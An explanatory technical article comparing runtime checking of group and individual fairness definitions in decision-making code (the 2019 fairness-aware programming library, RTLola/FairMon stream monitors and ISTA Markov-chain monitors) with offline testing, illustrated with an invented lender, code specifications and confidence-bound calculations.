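# Runtime Checking of Fairness Definitions in Decision-Making Code, Compared with Offline Fairness Testing

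## Group-fairness definitions and the points at which software can be checked

Runtime fairness checking is a programming technique for software that makes decisions about people. The developer writes a definition of fairness into the code, such as a rule that the program must select women at no less than 0.8 times the rate of men, and the program checks its decisions against that definition as it runs. In offline fairness testing, the older practice, the developer computes the same measures by running the program on stored or invented cases instead of live ones. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky (2019) proposed the runtime version in *Fairness-Aware Programming* and built a Python library for it. Research groups in Austria and Germany have since extended the idea.

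A fairness check examines a decision procedure, which is a function, handwritten or learned from data, that takes a person's record and returns a decision. For example, a lender's procedure takes a loan application and returns "approve" or "reject". A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, that the check uses to sort people into groups. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. If a lender approves 200 of 400 women, the selection rate for women is 50%.

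Withholding the protected attribute from the procedure rarely works as a substitute for checking fairness. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) explains that other fields in the record often predict the missing attribute. For example, a first name often indicates a person's sex. The check therefore needs the protected attribute even where the procedure never reads it.

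### One lender, several verdicts

Imagine a lender that has decided on 1,000 applications, 400 from women and 600 from men. The table splits the same people twice, once by income and once by whether they would repay. (A real lender could not fill in the last two rows, since a rejected applicant never gets the chance to repay. These numbers are invented, so the difficulty does not arise.)

| Applicants | Women approved | Rate | Men approved | Rate |
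|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 of 400 | 50% | 420 of 600 | 70% |
| Income above 30,000 | 80 of 100 | 80% | 360 of 450 | 80% |
| Income of 30,000 or less | 120 of 300 | 40% | 60 of 150 | 40% |
| Would repay | 160 of 200 | 80% | 384 of 480 | 80% |
| Would default | 40 of 200 | 20% | 36 of 120 | 30% |

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, is the requirement that selection rates differ between groups by no more than a stated amount. Write *D* = 1 for an approval, *G* for the applicant's group (*w* or *m*) and ε for the tolerance:

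$$|\Pr(D=1 \mid G=w) - \Pr(D=1 \mid G=m)| \leq \varepsilon$$

With ε set at 0.05, the lender fails: the rates are 0.50 and 0.70, and the difference is 0.20. The same idea also comes as a ratio:

$$\frac{\Pr(D=1 \mid G=w)}{\Pr(D=1 \mid G=m)} \geq 0.8$$

Here the ratio is 0.50 / 0.70, or about 0.71, and the lender fails again. The difference and the ratio can give different results. An employer that hires 2% of women and 4% of men has a difference of only 0.02 but a ratio of 0.5. Approval rates of 75% and 90% give a ratio of 0.83, which passes, and a difference of 0.15, which fails. When favourable decisions are rare, the ratio is usually the stricter test.

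Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, brought the ratio into computer science and took the 0.8 from American employment regulation. The 1978 guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that deals with discrimination at work, contain a "four-fifths rule". Under the EEOC's 2024 text, enforcement agencies will generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap may still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers.

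Software versions of the four-fifths rule dropped much of that hedging. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that the ratio computer scientists use is a poor substitute for the law. Regulators with limited resources use the four-fifths rule as a screen in employment cases, while courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance and then consider whether the employer had a business reason for the practice. Watkins and colleagues also object to the formula. Feldman and colleagues divide by the majority group's rate, which is not always the highest, and the ratio depends on which outcome is counted. If a lender approves 90% of women and 95% of men, the approval ratio is about 0.95, well above the 0.8 threshold, yet the lender rejects women twice as often as men.

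The rule's official standing is also in doubt. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its part of the guidelines, with final action projected for November, though other agencies could keep applying theirs. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. A developer who writes 0.8 into a loan program is therefore adopting a convention from hiring, and passing the check does not settle whether the program is legal.

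Hardt and colleagues raise a deeper objection to demographic parity, whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. A lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully among the men and approving women who cannot repay, as long as the approval rates matched. A lender that makes no mistakes can also fail it. In the table, 80% of the men and 50% of the women would repay, so such a lender would approve 480 men and 200 women. Its ratio of approval rates would be 0.625, worse than the actual lender's.

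The best reply I know of in this literature concerns where the accuracy comes from.

Feldman and colleagues point out that a loss of accuracy may be desirable if the accuracy came from past discriminatory decisions. This argument is stronger for hiring, where the recorded outcome is often a manager's earlier judgement, than for loans, where it is whether the borrower repaid.

Conditional statistical parity narrows the comparison to people who share some legitimate factor *L*:

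$$|\Pr(D=1 \mid L=l, G=w) - \Pr(D=1 \mid L=l, G=m)| \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for each value } l$$

If income is the factor, the lender passes with differences of zero, because it approves 80% of higher earners and 40% of lower earners, whatever their sex. The overall gap arises because three quarters of the men are higher earners and only a quarter of the women are. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a university where men and women apply to departments in different proportions. Admissions can then look unfair overall even though every department is fair, a pattern statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

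Baumeister and colleagues leave the choice of a "legitimate" factor to the background knowledge of whoever writes the definition, but income may itself reflect the discrimination that the check was meant to find. Each added factor also leaves fewer applicants in each group. Only 100 of the 1,000 applicants are women with higher incomes.

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, conditions on the outcome instead. Let *Y* = 1 stand for an applicant who would repay. The true positive rate is the share of those applicants whom the lender approves, and equal opportunity requires it to be the same in both groups, or in a version with a tolerance:

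$$|\Pr(D=1 \mid Y=1, G=w) - \Pr(D=1 \mid Y=1, G=m)| \leq \varepsilon$$

The lender approves 160 of the 200 women who would repay and 384 of the 480 men. Both rates are 80%, so it passes.

Equalized odds keeps that condition and adds a second one for the false positive rate, the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves:

$$|\Pr(D=1 \mid Y=y, G=w) - \Pr(D=1 \mid Y=y, G=m)| \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

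The lender fails equalized odds because it approves 20% of the women who would default and 30% of the men who would, a difference of 0.10. A false positive is lucky for a borrower, but with a score such as COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, it means that someone who does not reoffend is labeled high-risk. A perfectly accurate procedure satisfies both equal opportunity and equalized odds, which is a large part of their appeal to Hardt and colleagues.

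Individual fairness compares people rather than groups, and requires that similar individuals receive similar decisions. Applying it requires a measure of similarity, and Hardt and colleagues note that a suitable one can be hard to find.

The group definitions are much easier to compute. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds depend only on the joint statistics of group, decision and outcome, a property that Hardt and colleagues call "oblivious". With two groups and yes-or-no decisions and outcomes, there are eight combinations, so eight running counts are enough. Conditional statistical parity also requires splitting the counts by *L*. None of these checks requires inspecting the decision procedure itself. However, they can't distinguish situations that produce identical counts, even though those situations can differ in ways that matter to most people's sense of fairness.

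### Why one decision cannot refute a rate

Programmers already write expectations into code as assertions, which are conditions that should hold whenever execution reaches a certain line, such as *x* > 0. If the program reaches that line with *x* = −3, it stops and alerts the developer. That single execution refutes the claim that *x* is always positive, even if *x* is positive in every later execution.

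Albarghouthi and Vinitsky modelled their fairness checks on assertions, but they point out that the analogy is limited because most fairness definitions are statements about probabilities. A lender that rejects one woman may still approve 99% of women, and the ratio of women's approval rate to men's cannot be computed until the lender has decided on people from both groups. Even then, a few decisions are not enough for a reliable check. Suppose a lender approves each applicant with probability one half, regardless of sex. A program that checks the ratio after ten women and ten men, and reports a violation if it is below 0.8, will wrongly flag this lender about 28% of the time.

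The word "rate" can also mean either an observed frequency or an underlying probability. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, illustrate the difference with coin tosses. A program can track the share of heads so far exactly by updating one stored number after each toss. The coin's bias can't be observed directly, so a program can only estimate an interval that contains it with high probability. For the lender, "200 of 400 women approved" is an observed frequency, while "this procedure approves women half the time" is a claim about a probability, which includes women who have not applied yet. Refuting the second kind of claim takes many executions and some statistics.

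### Text, tests and live use

A developer can check a program against a fairness definition at three points. Static verification proves from the program's text that the definition holds, given a model of the population. An offline test runs the program on stored or generated inputs outside live use. A monitor is code that observes decisions during live use, without changing them, and reports whether the definition holds.

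Static verification covers every record that the program could receive under the population model, including combinations not yet seen in tests or real applications. An offline test shows how the finished program responds to records the tester chooses, such as the same application submitted twice with only the sex changed. A monitor records the people who actually apply and the decisions they get.

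The invented lender illustrates that last point. Its procedure approves 80% of higher earners and 40% of lower earners. Suppose the developer tested it on an old file of applications in which 60% of the women were higher earners. The women's selection rate in the test is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. If the men in the file resemble the men in the table, the ratio is 0.64 / 0.70, or 0.91, and the procedure passes. In live use, only a quarter of the women who apply are higher earners, and the ratio drops to 0.71 even though the code is the same. Researchers call such a difference between the people in the test and the people in live use a distribution shift.

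Whether a procedure satisfies demographic parity depends on the population it is applied to. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky accordingly define fairness relative to a distribution of inputs. A proof that assumes the wrong population model has the same weakness as a test on old data. Baumeister and colleagues note that learned procedures are often too complex, and have too many possible inputs, for static verification to be feasible. A monitor can instead treat the procedure as a black box.

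A runtime monitor of this kind cannot test the program on hypothetical applicants; Albarghouthi and Vinitsky deliberately restricted theirs to decisions that the program really makes. It also necessarily reports violations late, because its evidence consists of decisions about real people. By the time it has enough evidence to report a violation, the lender has already turned some of them down.

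## How a fairness definition is written into code

A programmer can track selection rates by writing counters for women, approved women, men and approved men, plus code to compare the two rates. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky built a library to replace all of this with a single line. Researchers in Germany and Austria later developed their own notations, which work on a feed of recorded events instead of inside the program. Demographic parity takes only a line or two in any of these notations, but the same requirement can behave differently in each.

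### A definition above the function

In the 2019 library, the developer writes the fairness definition directly above the decision procedure:

```
@spec(pr(r | s) / pr(r | ¬s) > 0.8)
def f(x, s):
    ...
```

Here `f` is the procedure, `x` holds the applicant's record, `s` is true if the applicant belongs to a minority, and `r` stands for whatever `f` returns. The expression `pr(r | s)` is the probability that a minority applicant receives the favourable decision, so the line requires a minority selection rate above 0.8 times everyone else's. (The syntax only imitates Python, which has no ¬ sign.)

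The line beginning with `@` is a decorator, a standard Python feature that wraps one function inside another. When the program calls `f`, the wrapper runs the original function, adds the new case to its running totals and re-evaluates the fairness definition. It then returns the decision unchanged, unless the totals give strong enough evidence of a violation, in which case it halts the program. The wrapper needs only inputs and results, so `f` can be a few handwritten rules or a call to a saved neural network. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky assume that `f` is a pure function, meaning that its result never depends on global variables. A hiring procedure that reads a shared count of remaining vacancies violates this assumption.

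A short grammar fixes which definitions a developer can write:

$$\text{Spec} ::= \text{ETerm} > c \;\mid\; \text{Spec} \wedge \text{Spec} \;\mid\; \text{Spec} \vee \text{Spec}$$

$$\text{ETerm} ::= \mathbb{E}[E] \;\mid\; \mathbb{E}[H] \;\mid\; c \;\mid\; \text{ETerm} \;\{+,-,\div,\times\}\; \text{ETerm}$$

A specification compares an arithmetic term with a constant *c*, or joins several such comparisons with "and" (∧) or "or" (∨). The terms are built from expectations (𝔼), which are averages over the whole population that applicants come from. *E* stands for a numerical expression about one run of the procedure, and *H* for one about two runs.

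Probabilities need no separate rule, because the probability of an event is the expectation of a quantity that equals 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. A conditional probability is a quotient of two expectations:

$$\Pr(r \mid s) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[r \wedge s]}{\mathbb{E}[s]}$$

In the previous section's invented example, 200 of the lender's 1,000 applicants are approved women and 400 are women, so the quotient is 0.2 / 0.4, or 50%. The library instead averages over the women alone, because dividing one uncertain estimate by another gives a less precise result. Expectations also cover procedures that return numbers. If `f` sets salaries, a developer can compare the average salaries of two groups.

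The grammar's only comparison is "greater than". To set an upper limit, the developer multiplies both sides by −1, so that "ratio < 1.2" becomes "−1 × ratio > −1.2". A limit on an absolute difference, as in the usual formula for demographic parity, becomes two inequalities joined by ∧. Conditional statistical parity needs only a longer condition. In one case study, Albarghouthi and Vinitsky require `pr(r | sex=f ∧ q) / pr(r | sex=m ∧ q) > 0.9`, where `q` marks people who meet a minimum qualification.

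### Hiring, similarity, proxies and recommendations

Albarghouthi and Vinitsky illustrate the language with four examples. In the first, a developer has trained a classifier that picks job applicants for interview, and has made sure that it satisfied a group-fairness definition on the data available at the time. That data may be old or biased, so the developer adds a specification for live use. It keeps the 0.8 limit shown above and uses ∧ to add an upper limit on the same ratio:

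```
pr(r | s) / pr(r | ¬s) < 1.2
```

The two limits are not quite symmetric. The check fails if the minority's rate is 1.22 times the majority's, but passes if the majority's rate is 1.22 times the minority's, because the ratio is then 0.82. Setting the upper limit at 1.25, which is 1 / 0.8, would treat the groups alike.

The second example concerns individual fairness, and it is where expressions over two runs come in. The developer writes a function `sim` that returns true if two applications are similar, and then limits how often similar applicants receive different decisions:

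```
@spec(pr(ra ≠ rb | sim(xa, xb)) < 0.1)
```

Here `xa` and `xb` are two applications drawn independently from the population, and `ra` and `rb` are the decisions on them. The grammar requires such expressions to be symmetric, so that swapping *a* and *b* changes nothing.

A pair definition takes more time and storage to check than a group definition, because the wrapper has to keep every past record and compare each new one with all of them. With a group definition, it can discard each applicant's record after updating a few totals. In Albarghouthi and Vinitsky's test on an ordinary Mac, the pair comparisons took about 0.015 seconds per decision with 10,000 stored cases and 0.6 seconds with a million. That is fast enough for many uses, but the lender has to keep a growing file of personal records.

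The result also depends heavily on `sim`. In the case study, two people counted as similar if their education levels differed by at most two, and the limit on how often similar people could receive different decisions was 0.05. The classifier, which predicted whether someone had a high income, gave different decisions in about 45% of similar pairs. Even among people with identical education, if a share *p* receive the favourable decision, two picked at random receive different decisions with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is below 0.05 only if *p* is under about 2.6% or over 97.4%. To pass, the classifier would have had to give almost everyone with the same education the same decision, largely regardless of their other attributes, so the failure reflects the choice of `sim` more than the classifier.

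The third example is a shop that sets prices partly by the customer's browser. The developers have concluded from their data that browser type is not a proxy for minority status, and want to know if that stays true:

```
@spec(1 - (en(b | s) + en(s | b)) / en(b, s) < 0.05)
```

The function `en` is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a value is, and `en(b | s)` is the uncertainty that remains about the browser once minority status is known. The left-hand side is 0 if browser and minority status are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Suppose there are two browsers, half of the customers belong to the minority, and 60% of the minority but only 40% of the others use the first browser. The left-hand side is then about 0.015, and the check passes. If the shares are 70% and 30% instead, it is about 0.063, and the check fails.

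This specification does not include the price, so the check concerns the customers and would give the same result if the shop charged everyone the same amount. The example also does not quite fit the grammar, which has only the four basic arithmetic operations. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky note that entropy translates into arithmetic over probabilities, but that translation needs a logarithm.

The fourth example is a film recommender whose developers don't want to cut male users off from films with a strong female lead:

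```
@spec(pr(femaleLead(r) | s = male) > 0.2)
```

This definition applies a developer's own function to the recommendation and sets a minimum for one group without comparing it to another. So a recommender that showed such films to 21% of men and 80% of women would pass.

Albarghouthi and Vinitsky describe the library as a prototype. They link to the code of FairSquare, an earlier verification tool from which they took their test classifiers, but not to their own. There is no known public release of the library, and no known account of its use outside the paper's case studies. Later groups took up the idea and built their own tools.

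### Definitions the 2019 language leaves out

An expression in this language can refer to the inputs the procedure received and the results it returned, but several well-known definitions cannot be written with these alone.

Checking a causal definition of fairness requires running the procedure on hypothetical inputs. The check in the browser example can detect that browser type is associated with minority status, but not that the browser affects the price. Showing that effect requires changing only the browser in a customer's record and running the procedure again. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky write that the specification would have to be able to call the procedure to handle such definitions.

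The original definition of individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in 2012, has a related problem. It applies to procedures that involve chance, and requires that similar people face similar probabilities of each decision. Suppose a procedure approves one applicant with probability 0.9 and a very similar applicant with probability 0.3. If it runs once for each applicant, it may approve both. The monitor would have to submit each application many times to estimate the two probabilities. The similarity example above is a weaker substitute. It limits the share of similar pairs who receive different decisions, but guarantees nothing to any particular pair.

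Checking equalized odds or equal opportunity requires knowing outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid. An outcome is neither an input to the procedure nor its result, and it usually becomes known long after the wrapper has returned the decision. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky leave out these definitions as belonging to supervised learning, where the developer has labelled data. I think this is the most serious gap, because much of the public argument about risk scores has been about error rates.

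An annotation on a single function also cannot express timing, as Baumeister and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper. A rule about reoffending "within two years of the assessment" needs a clock and a way to connect two events about the same person, and the annotation provides neither.

### Streams of events

Baumeister and colleagues, at the CISPA research centre in Germany, write fairness definitions in RTLola, a specification language for monitoring systems in real time. Engineers had already used it to monitor unmanned aircraft and computer networks. An RTLola specification is separate from the decision procedure and describes streams, which are sequences of values that arrive over time. Input streams carry data from the monitored system, output streams compute new values from other streams, and a trigger raises an alarm when its condition becomes true.

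The following specification, adapted from an example by the same group, raises an alarm if a payment system has blocked more than 10% of payments in the past minute:

```
input blocked : Bool
output yes @10s := blocked.aggregate(over: 60s, using: Σ)
output total @10s := blocked.aggregate(over: 60s, using: count)
output share @10s := yes / total
trigger share > 0.1
```

The first output stream counts the blocked payments, and the second counts all payments. The third divides the first by the second. `@10s` makes the monitor recompute all three every ten seconds.

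A fairness definition usually needs a separate stream for each person. RTLola creates one with `spawn`, updates it with `eval` and deletes it with `close`. Baumeister and colleagues used this to write the true-positive half of equalized odds for the COMPAS reoffending score. The monitor receives one event when a defendant gets a score and another if that defendant reoffends. For each defendant, one stream counts the days since the assessment and another records any new offence. After 730 days, a third stream records whether a defendant who reoffended had a score above 6, which counts as high risk. The monitor then deletes the defendant's streams to free memory.

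For each ethnic group, one more stream counts reoffenders and another counts the reoffenders whom COMPAS rated high-risk. Dividing the second count by the first gives the group's true positive rate, and the trigger fires if the highest and lowest rates differ by more than 0.1. The counts start at 100 and 50 instead of zero, as if the monitor had already seen 100 reoffenders in each group and COMPAS had rated half of them high-risk. This dampens the large swings in the rates over the first few cases, which would otherwise set off false alarms.

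A developer could do much of this by storing the events in an ordinary database and running a query after each one. Baumeister and colleagues compared the approaches on simulated university applications and found that RTLola was faster than both SQLite, a common small database, and RisingWave, a database designed for streams. SQLite took more than 100 seconds to check conditional statistical parity for 500 applicants.

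The drawback was that the specification took effort to write. The COMPAS check needed 30 lines for half of one fairness definition. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that writing such specifications is error-prone even for experts. Its tool, also called FairMon, adds operators for probabilities to RTLola. The expression `a.prob(given: g)` is the share of cases with `g` that also have `a`. Optional arguments restrict it to a recent period (`over:`) or mix in a starting assumption (`prior:`) with a chosen weight (`confidence:`). A new data type for probabilities makes the monitor report an error immediately if a computed value is below 0 or above 1.

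With these operators, the COMPAS specification shrinks from 30 lines to 13 and from seven output streams to three. Baumeister and colleagues say the short version expresses the same behaviour, but the printed listings differ. The short one omits the starting totals of 50 and 100, and it updates the rate as soon as someone reoffends, whereas the long one does so only when the two years are up. Restoring the starting totals would take only two more arguments, so the operators still account for most of the reduction in length.

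The one-line example of equalized odds that opens the FairMon paper has a trigger that computes `y_hat.prob(given: g ∧ ¬y)`, where `y_hat` is the prediction and `y` the true outcome, and subtracts the same expression with `¬g` in place of `g`. It raises an alarm if the absolute difference exceeds ε. Both conditions contain `¬y`, so the line compares only false positive rates. A full check needs a second trigger with `y` in place of `¬y`. A developer who copied the line unchanged would miss a system that wrongly rejected creditworthy applicants from one group more often than those from another.

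FairMon is publicly available and includes a specification editor and live plots of the rates. It reads events from a file or an online feed, so its user needs the decision records but not the program's source code. The 2019 library requires someone who can edit the program.

### Transition probabilities

The third notation comes from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA). *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) models the monitored system as a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. For a lender, the chain goes from a start state to a state for the applicant's group, *A* or *B*. It then goes to *Y* if the lender approves the loan or *N* if it does not, and returns to the start.

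The basic element of the language is a transition probability. The expression ρ(*Y* | *A*) is the probability that the chain moves from *A* to *Y*, which is group *A*'s selection rate. A probabilistic specification expression combines these terms arithmetically. Demographic parity is ρ(*Y* | *A*) − ρ(*Y* | *B*), and the ratio version is ρ(*Y* | *A*) ÷ ρ(*Y* | *B*).

What these expressions mean depends on how the developer draws the states. Suppose that each applicant state also includes a credit score from 1 to 4, so that *A*₃ is an applicant from group *A* with a score of 3. Then ρ(*Y* | *A*₃) − ρ(*Y* | *B*₃) compares applicants with equal scores, which is conditional statistical parity. To recover group *A*'s overall selection rate, the developer has to weight each score by how often it occurs, with *S* as the start state:

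$$\Pr(Y \mid A) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{4} \rho(A_i \mid S)\,\rho(Y \mid A_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{4} \rho(A_i \mid S)}$$

Henzinger and colleagues use a wider language of bounded specification expressions when the scores influence the decisions but the monitor cannot see them. These expressions are built from functions that assign a number to any stretch of, say, ten consecutive observations, and the monitor averages that number over the run. The language can express a gap in average salary between two groups. If the monitor can see the scores, the language can also express how often, within ten consecutive events, the lender treated two people from different groups differently despite their equal scores.

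The wider language requires stronger assumptions. The chain must already have settled into its long-run behaviour when monitoring begins, and the user must supply an upper limit on its mixing time, which is roughly how long its starting point affects it. A developer is unlikely to know such a limit for a real lender. Monitoring transition probabilities in a fully visible chain requires neither assumption and gives more precise results.

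Henzinger and colleagues compare their work directly with Albarghouthi and Vinitsky's 2019 language. The ISTA monitors assume a Markov chain, which is more general than the 2019 assumption that applicants are independent draws from a fixed population. They also produce narrower confidence intervals on most expressions over transition probabilities, because they estimate the value of the whole expression where they can, while the 2019 library estimates each part and adds up the errors.

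The ISTA language, however, covers only group fairness. The ten-event window above can compare only people who applied close together, while the 2019 language can compare any two people in the history. The ISTA expressions also lack "and" and "or", though Henzinger and colleagues say they could add these in the same way as the 2019 library. Baumeister and colleagues object that raw events may need processing before they fit the states of a chain, whereas RTLola does this processing inside the specification. Cano and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the ISTA language, note that a monitor built for such a broad class of properties is not optimised for particular fairness measures.

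Henzinger and colleagues define the value of a fairness expression by the run that the monitor observes, rather than by an average over possible runs. Suppose a company has two screening programs, one that favours men by 0.8 and one that favours women by 0.8, and it picks one by a coin toss to use permanently. Under this definition, the value is 0.8 or −0.8, depending on which program was picked. That seems the right choice for a runtime check, because every applicant faces a heavily biased program even though the average over the coin toss is 0.

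### One requirement in three notations

Take demographic parity with a tolerance of 0.05 for the invented lender. In the 2019 language, with `w` true for women, it takes two inequalities:

```
@spec(pr(r | w) - pr(r | ¬w) > -0.05 ∧
      pr(r | ¬w) - pr(r | w) > -0.05)
```

In RTLola with FairMon's operators, the developer writes the violation instead of the requirement:

```
trigger abs(approved.prob(given: w) - approved.prob(given: ¬w)) > 0.05
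```

In the ISTA notation, with *W* and *M* as the states for women and men, the expression contains no tolerance at all:

$$\rho(Y \mid W) - \rho(Y \mid M)$$

The lender approved 50% of women and 70% of men, a difference of −0.20. RTLola's trigger compares the observed frequencies with the threshold, so it raises an alarm immediately. It would do the same if the gap came from the first twenty applicants, unless the developer had set a prior. The 2019 library treats the rates as estimates of underlying probabilities and reports a violation only when the evidence reaches a confidence level the developer has chosen. The ISTA monitor returns an interval around −0.20 after each decision, and the user then compares that interval with 0.05.

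I would choose between them mainly by what the check has to cover. If the rule concerns outcomes that arrive months later, I would use RTLola, though its statistical uncertainty has to be handled by tuning. For selection rates where a false alarm would cause serious problems, I would use the ISTA monitor, which has stronger guarantees. The 2019 language is in theory the most convenient of the three, and it is the only one that can compare any two past applicants, but a developer would have to rebuild the library first.

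### Declarations that govern training, and libraries that measure

Some systems accept a definition that looks almost identical to these and use it for a different purpose. Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, in *Seldonian Toolkit*, describe software in which a user states demographic parity for men and women as follows, where PR is the positive rate, another name for the selection rate:

```
abs((PR | [Male]) - (PR | [Female])) - 0.15 ≤ 0
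```

The user also states an acceptable probability that the constraint fails, such as 0.001. The toolkit then splits a stored data set in two. It trains a candidate model on one part and uses the other to test whether the model would satisfy the constraint on new data with the required confidence. The toolkit returns the model if it passes the test, and otherwise returns the message "No Solution Found".

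That refusal is useful because ordinary training software always returns a model. In a demonstration with synthetic house prices, Hoag and colleagues required equal accuracy in two postal areas. The toolkit returned no model until it had about 1,000 records, and the models it then returned met the requirement on new data. Standard linear regression returned a model every time, and every model violated the requirement. However, the toolkit's guarantee covers only new data that resembles the stored data. Hoag and colleagues list handling differences between training and live data as a possible extension.

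*OmniFair* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2021) uses a declaration with three parts: a function that sorts people into groups, a function that computes a fairness measure for each group, and the largest difference allowed between groups. Because the first two are ordinary code, a developer can define combined groups, such as women of a particular ethnicity, or invent a new measure. OmniFair turns the declaration into weights on the training examples, so that errors on some people count for more than errors on others. It searches for weights that keep accuracy as high as possible while meeting the declared limit. Most training software already accepts such weights, so the method works without changes to the learning algorithm. Zhang and colleagues warn that the resulting model may still exceed the limit on other test data.

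Neither system uses the declaration after training ends, and the finished model contains nothing that checks its live decisions. Monitoring therefore complements training under a constraint. The developer in the hiring example had already trained a classifier to be fair, and added `@spec` because the applicant pool might change.

Metric libraries such as Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 help data scientists evaluate a model's fairness, and Fairlearn also includes algorithms for training fairer classifiers. To measure fairness, the developer passes a set of decisions to a function, which returns a number for that set. A lender could do this every night with the day's decisions, which would come close to monitoring. The lender would still have to write the code that collects the records, repeats the calculation and decides when a bad number justifies an alarm. That last step is harder than it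 looks, because the more nights the lender checks, the more likely it is to get at least one bad number by chance.

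## How many decisions it takes to establish a violation

When a program has selected 30% of one group and 50% of another, the gap may come from the program or from chance. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky's library puts a margin of error around each rate and reports a violation only if no values within the margins would satisfy the definition. The number of decisions needed to establish a violation depends on how far the program is from the limit the definition sets and on the size of the smaller group. It also depends heavily on how often the program checks.

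### From running sums to a verdict

After every decision, the wrapper around the decision procedure updates a running sum and a count for each probability in the specification, then divides the sum by the count to estimate that probability.

It then attaches a margin of error to each estimate. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky use Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result about averages of independent, bounded quantities. For *n* values between 0 and 1, its usual form is:

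$$\Pr(|\text{estimate} - \text{true value}| \geq \varepsilon) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable failure probability δ gives the margin:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many cases. The formula has to cover every possible true rate, including the worst case, so its margin is often wider than necessary. The 2019 paper uses 0.5 in the exponent instead of 2, which doubles every margin, so that the same formula also covers comparisons between pairs of people. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky mention that tighter bounds exist for group definitions.

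The third step combines the margins of the individual estimates. When the wrapper adds two estimates, it adds their margins and their failure probabilities. The failure probabilities can be added because the chance that at least one estimate is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances, a rule called the union bound. For a quotient, the wrapper uses the largest possible deviation as the margin. In the paper's example, the estimates are 10 ± 4 and 20 ± 4, each with failure probability 0.1. The quotient could be as high as 14/16, or 0.875, so the result is 0.5 ± 0.375 with failure probability 0.2. This symmetric margin allows values down to 0.125, although the quotient can't fall below 6/24, or 0.25. If the range of the denominator includes zero, the result is "unknown".

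Finally, the wrapper compares the range with the limit in the specification. For a requirement such as "ratio > 0.8", the verdict is "true" if the whole range is above 0.8, "false" if none of it is, and "unknown" otherwise. The program halts only if the verdict is "false" and the accumulated failure probability is small enough for the developer's chosen confidence level. Because it also keeps running when the verdict is "unknown", the absence of an alarm does not mean the program has passed.

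Specifications with "and" or "or" need one more rule, for combining an unknown verdict with another one. The paper's printed rule is that "unknown and *X*" is false, while "unknown or *X*" equals *X*. Ordinary three-valued logic gives a definite answer only if the unknown part could not change it:

| Combination | Printed rule | Three-valued logic |
|---|---|---|
| unknown and true | false | unknown |
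| unknown and false | false | false |
| unknown and unknown | false | unknown |
| unknown or true | true | true |
| unknown or false | false | unknown |
| unknown or unknown | unknown | unknown |

The printed rule is wrong in three of the six rows. After the first applicant, the program has seen only one group, so any comparison between groups is unknown. Under the printed rule, a specification that joins two such comparisons with "and" would be false. Because Albarghouthi and Vinitsky give "unknown" a failure probability of zero, the program would halt after a single decision with apparent certainty. The error would affect their hiring example, which sets a lower and an upper limit on the ratio, and any version of demographic parity with a tolerance on both sides.

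This is probably a slip in the text. The stated reason for the rule, that an unknown could take either value, supports the right-hand column. Both case studies use a single comparison, so they never apply the rule. Anyone rebuilding the library should use the three-valued version.

### What 90% confidence means

In Albarghouthi and Vinitsky's mathematics, a confidence level of 90% means that if a program satisfies the definition, the chance of a false report is at most 10%. The program's true selection rates are fixed, and only which applicants arrive is random. The mathematics therefore doesn't support their statement that a developer could have the library report a violation only if the probability that the specification is violated is at least 0.9.

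The probability that a flagged program is really unfair also depends on how common unfair programs are. Suppose a company monitors 100 programs, of which five violate their specifications, and the monitor catches all five. If it also flags 10% of the other 95, there will be nine or ten false alarms, and only about a third of the flagged programs will be unfair. If 50 of the 100 programs were unfair, the same monitor would be right about 91% of the time. (The 10% is an upper limit, and Hoeffding's margins are wide enough that the real rate of false alarms is usually lower.)

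### A worked example

Suppose group A makes up 40% of applicants and group B makes up 60%. The program selects 30% of group A and 50% of group B, so the ratio of A's selection rate to B's is 0.6, and the specification requires more than 0.8. The developer wants 95% confidence overall and divides the failure probability of 0.05 equally between the two rates. For simplicity, assume that the observed rates equal the true ones. In a real run they would fluctuate, and the violation could be established somewhat earlier or later.

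After 1,000 decisions, there are 400 applicants from group A and 600 from group B. The usual form of Hoeffding's inequality gives margins of 0.074 and 0.060. The highest ratio compatible with them is:

$$\frac{0.30 + 0.074}{0.50 - 0.060} \approx 0.85$$

This is above 0.8, so the verdict is "unknown". After 2,000 decisions the margins are 0.052 and 0.043, the highest possible ratio is about 0.77, and the verdict is "false". The highest possible ratio falls below 0.8 at about 1,500 decisions, or about 6,000 with the looser formula in the 2019 paper.

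A smaller violation takes many more decisions to establish. If the program selected 35% of group A instead of 30%, the ratio would be 0.7, halfway to the limit, and the check would need about 6,000 decisions even with the tighter formula. It would need about 6,100 with the original selection rates if only 5% of applicants were in group A, because enough members of that group would have to apply first.

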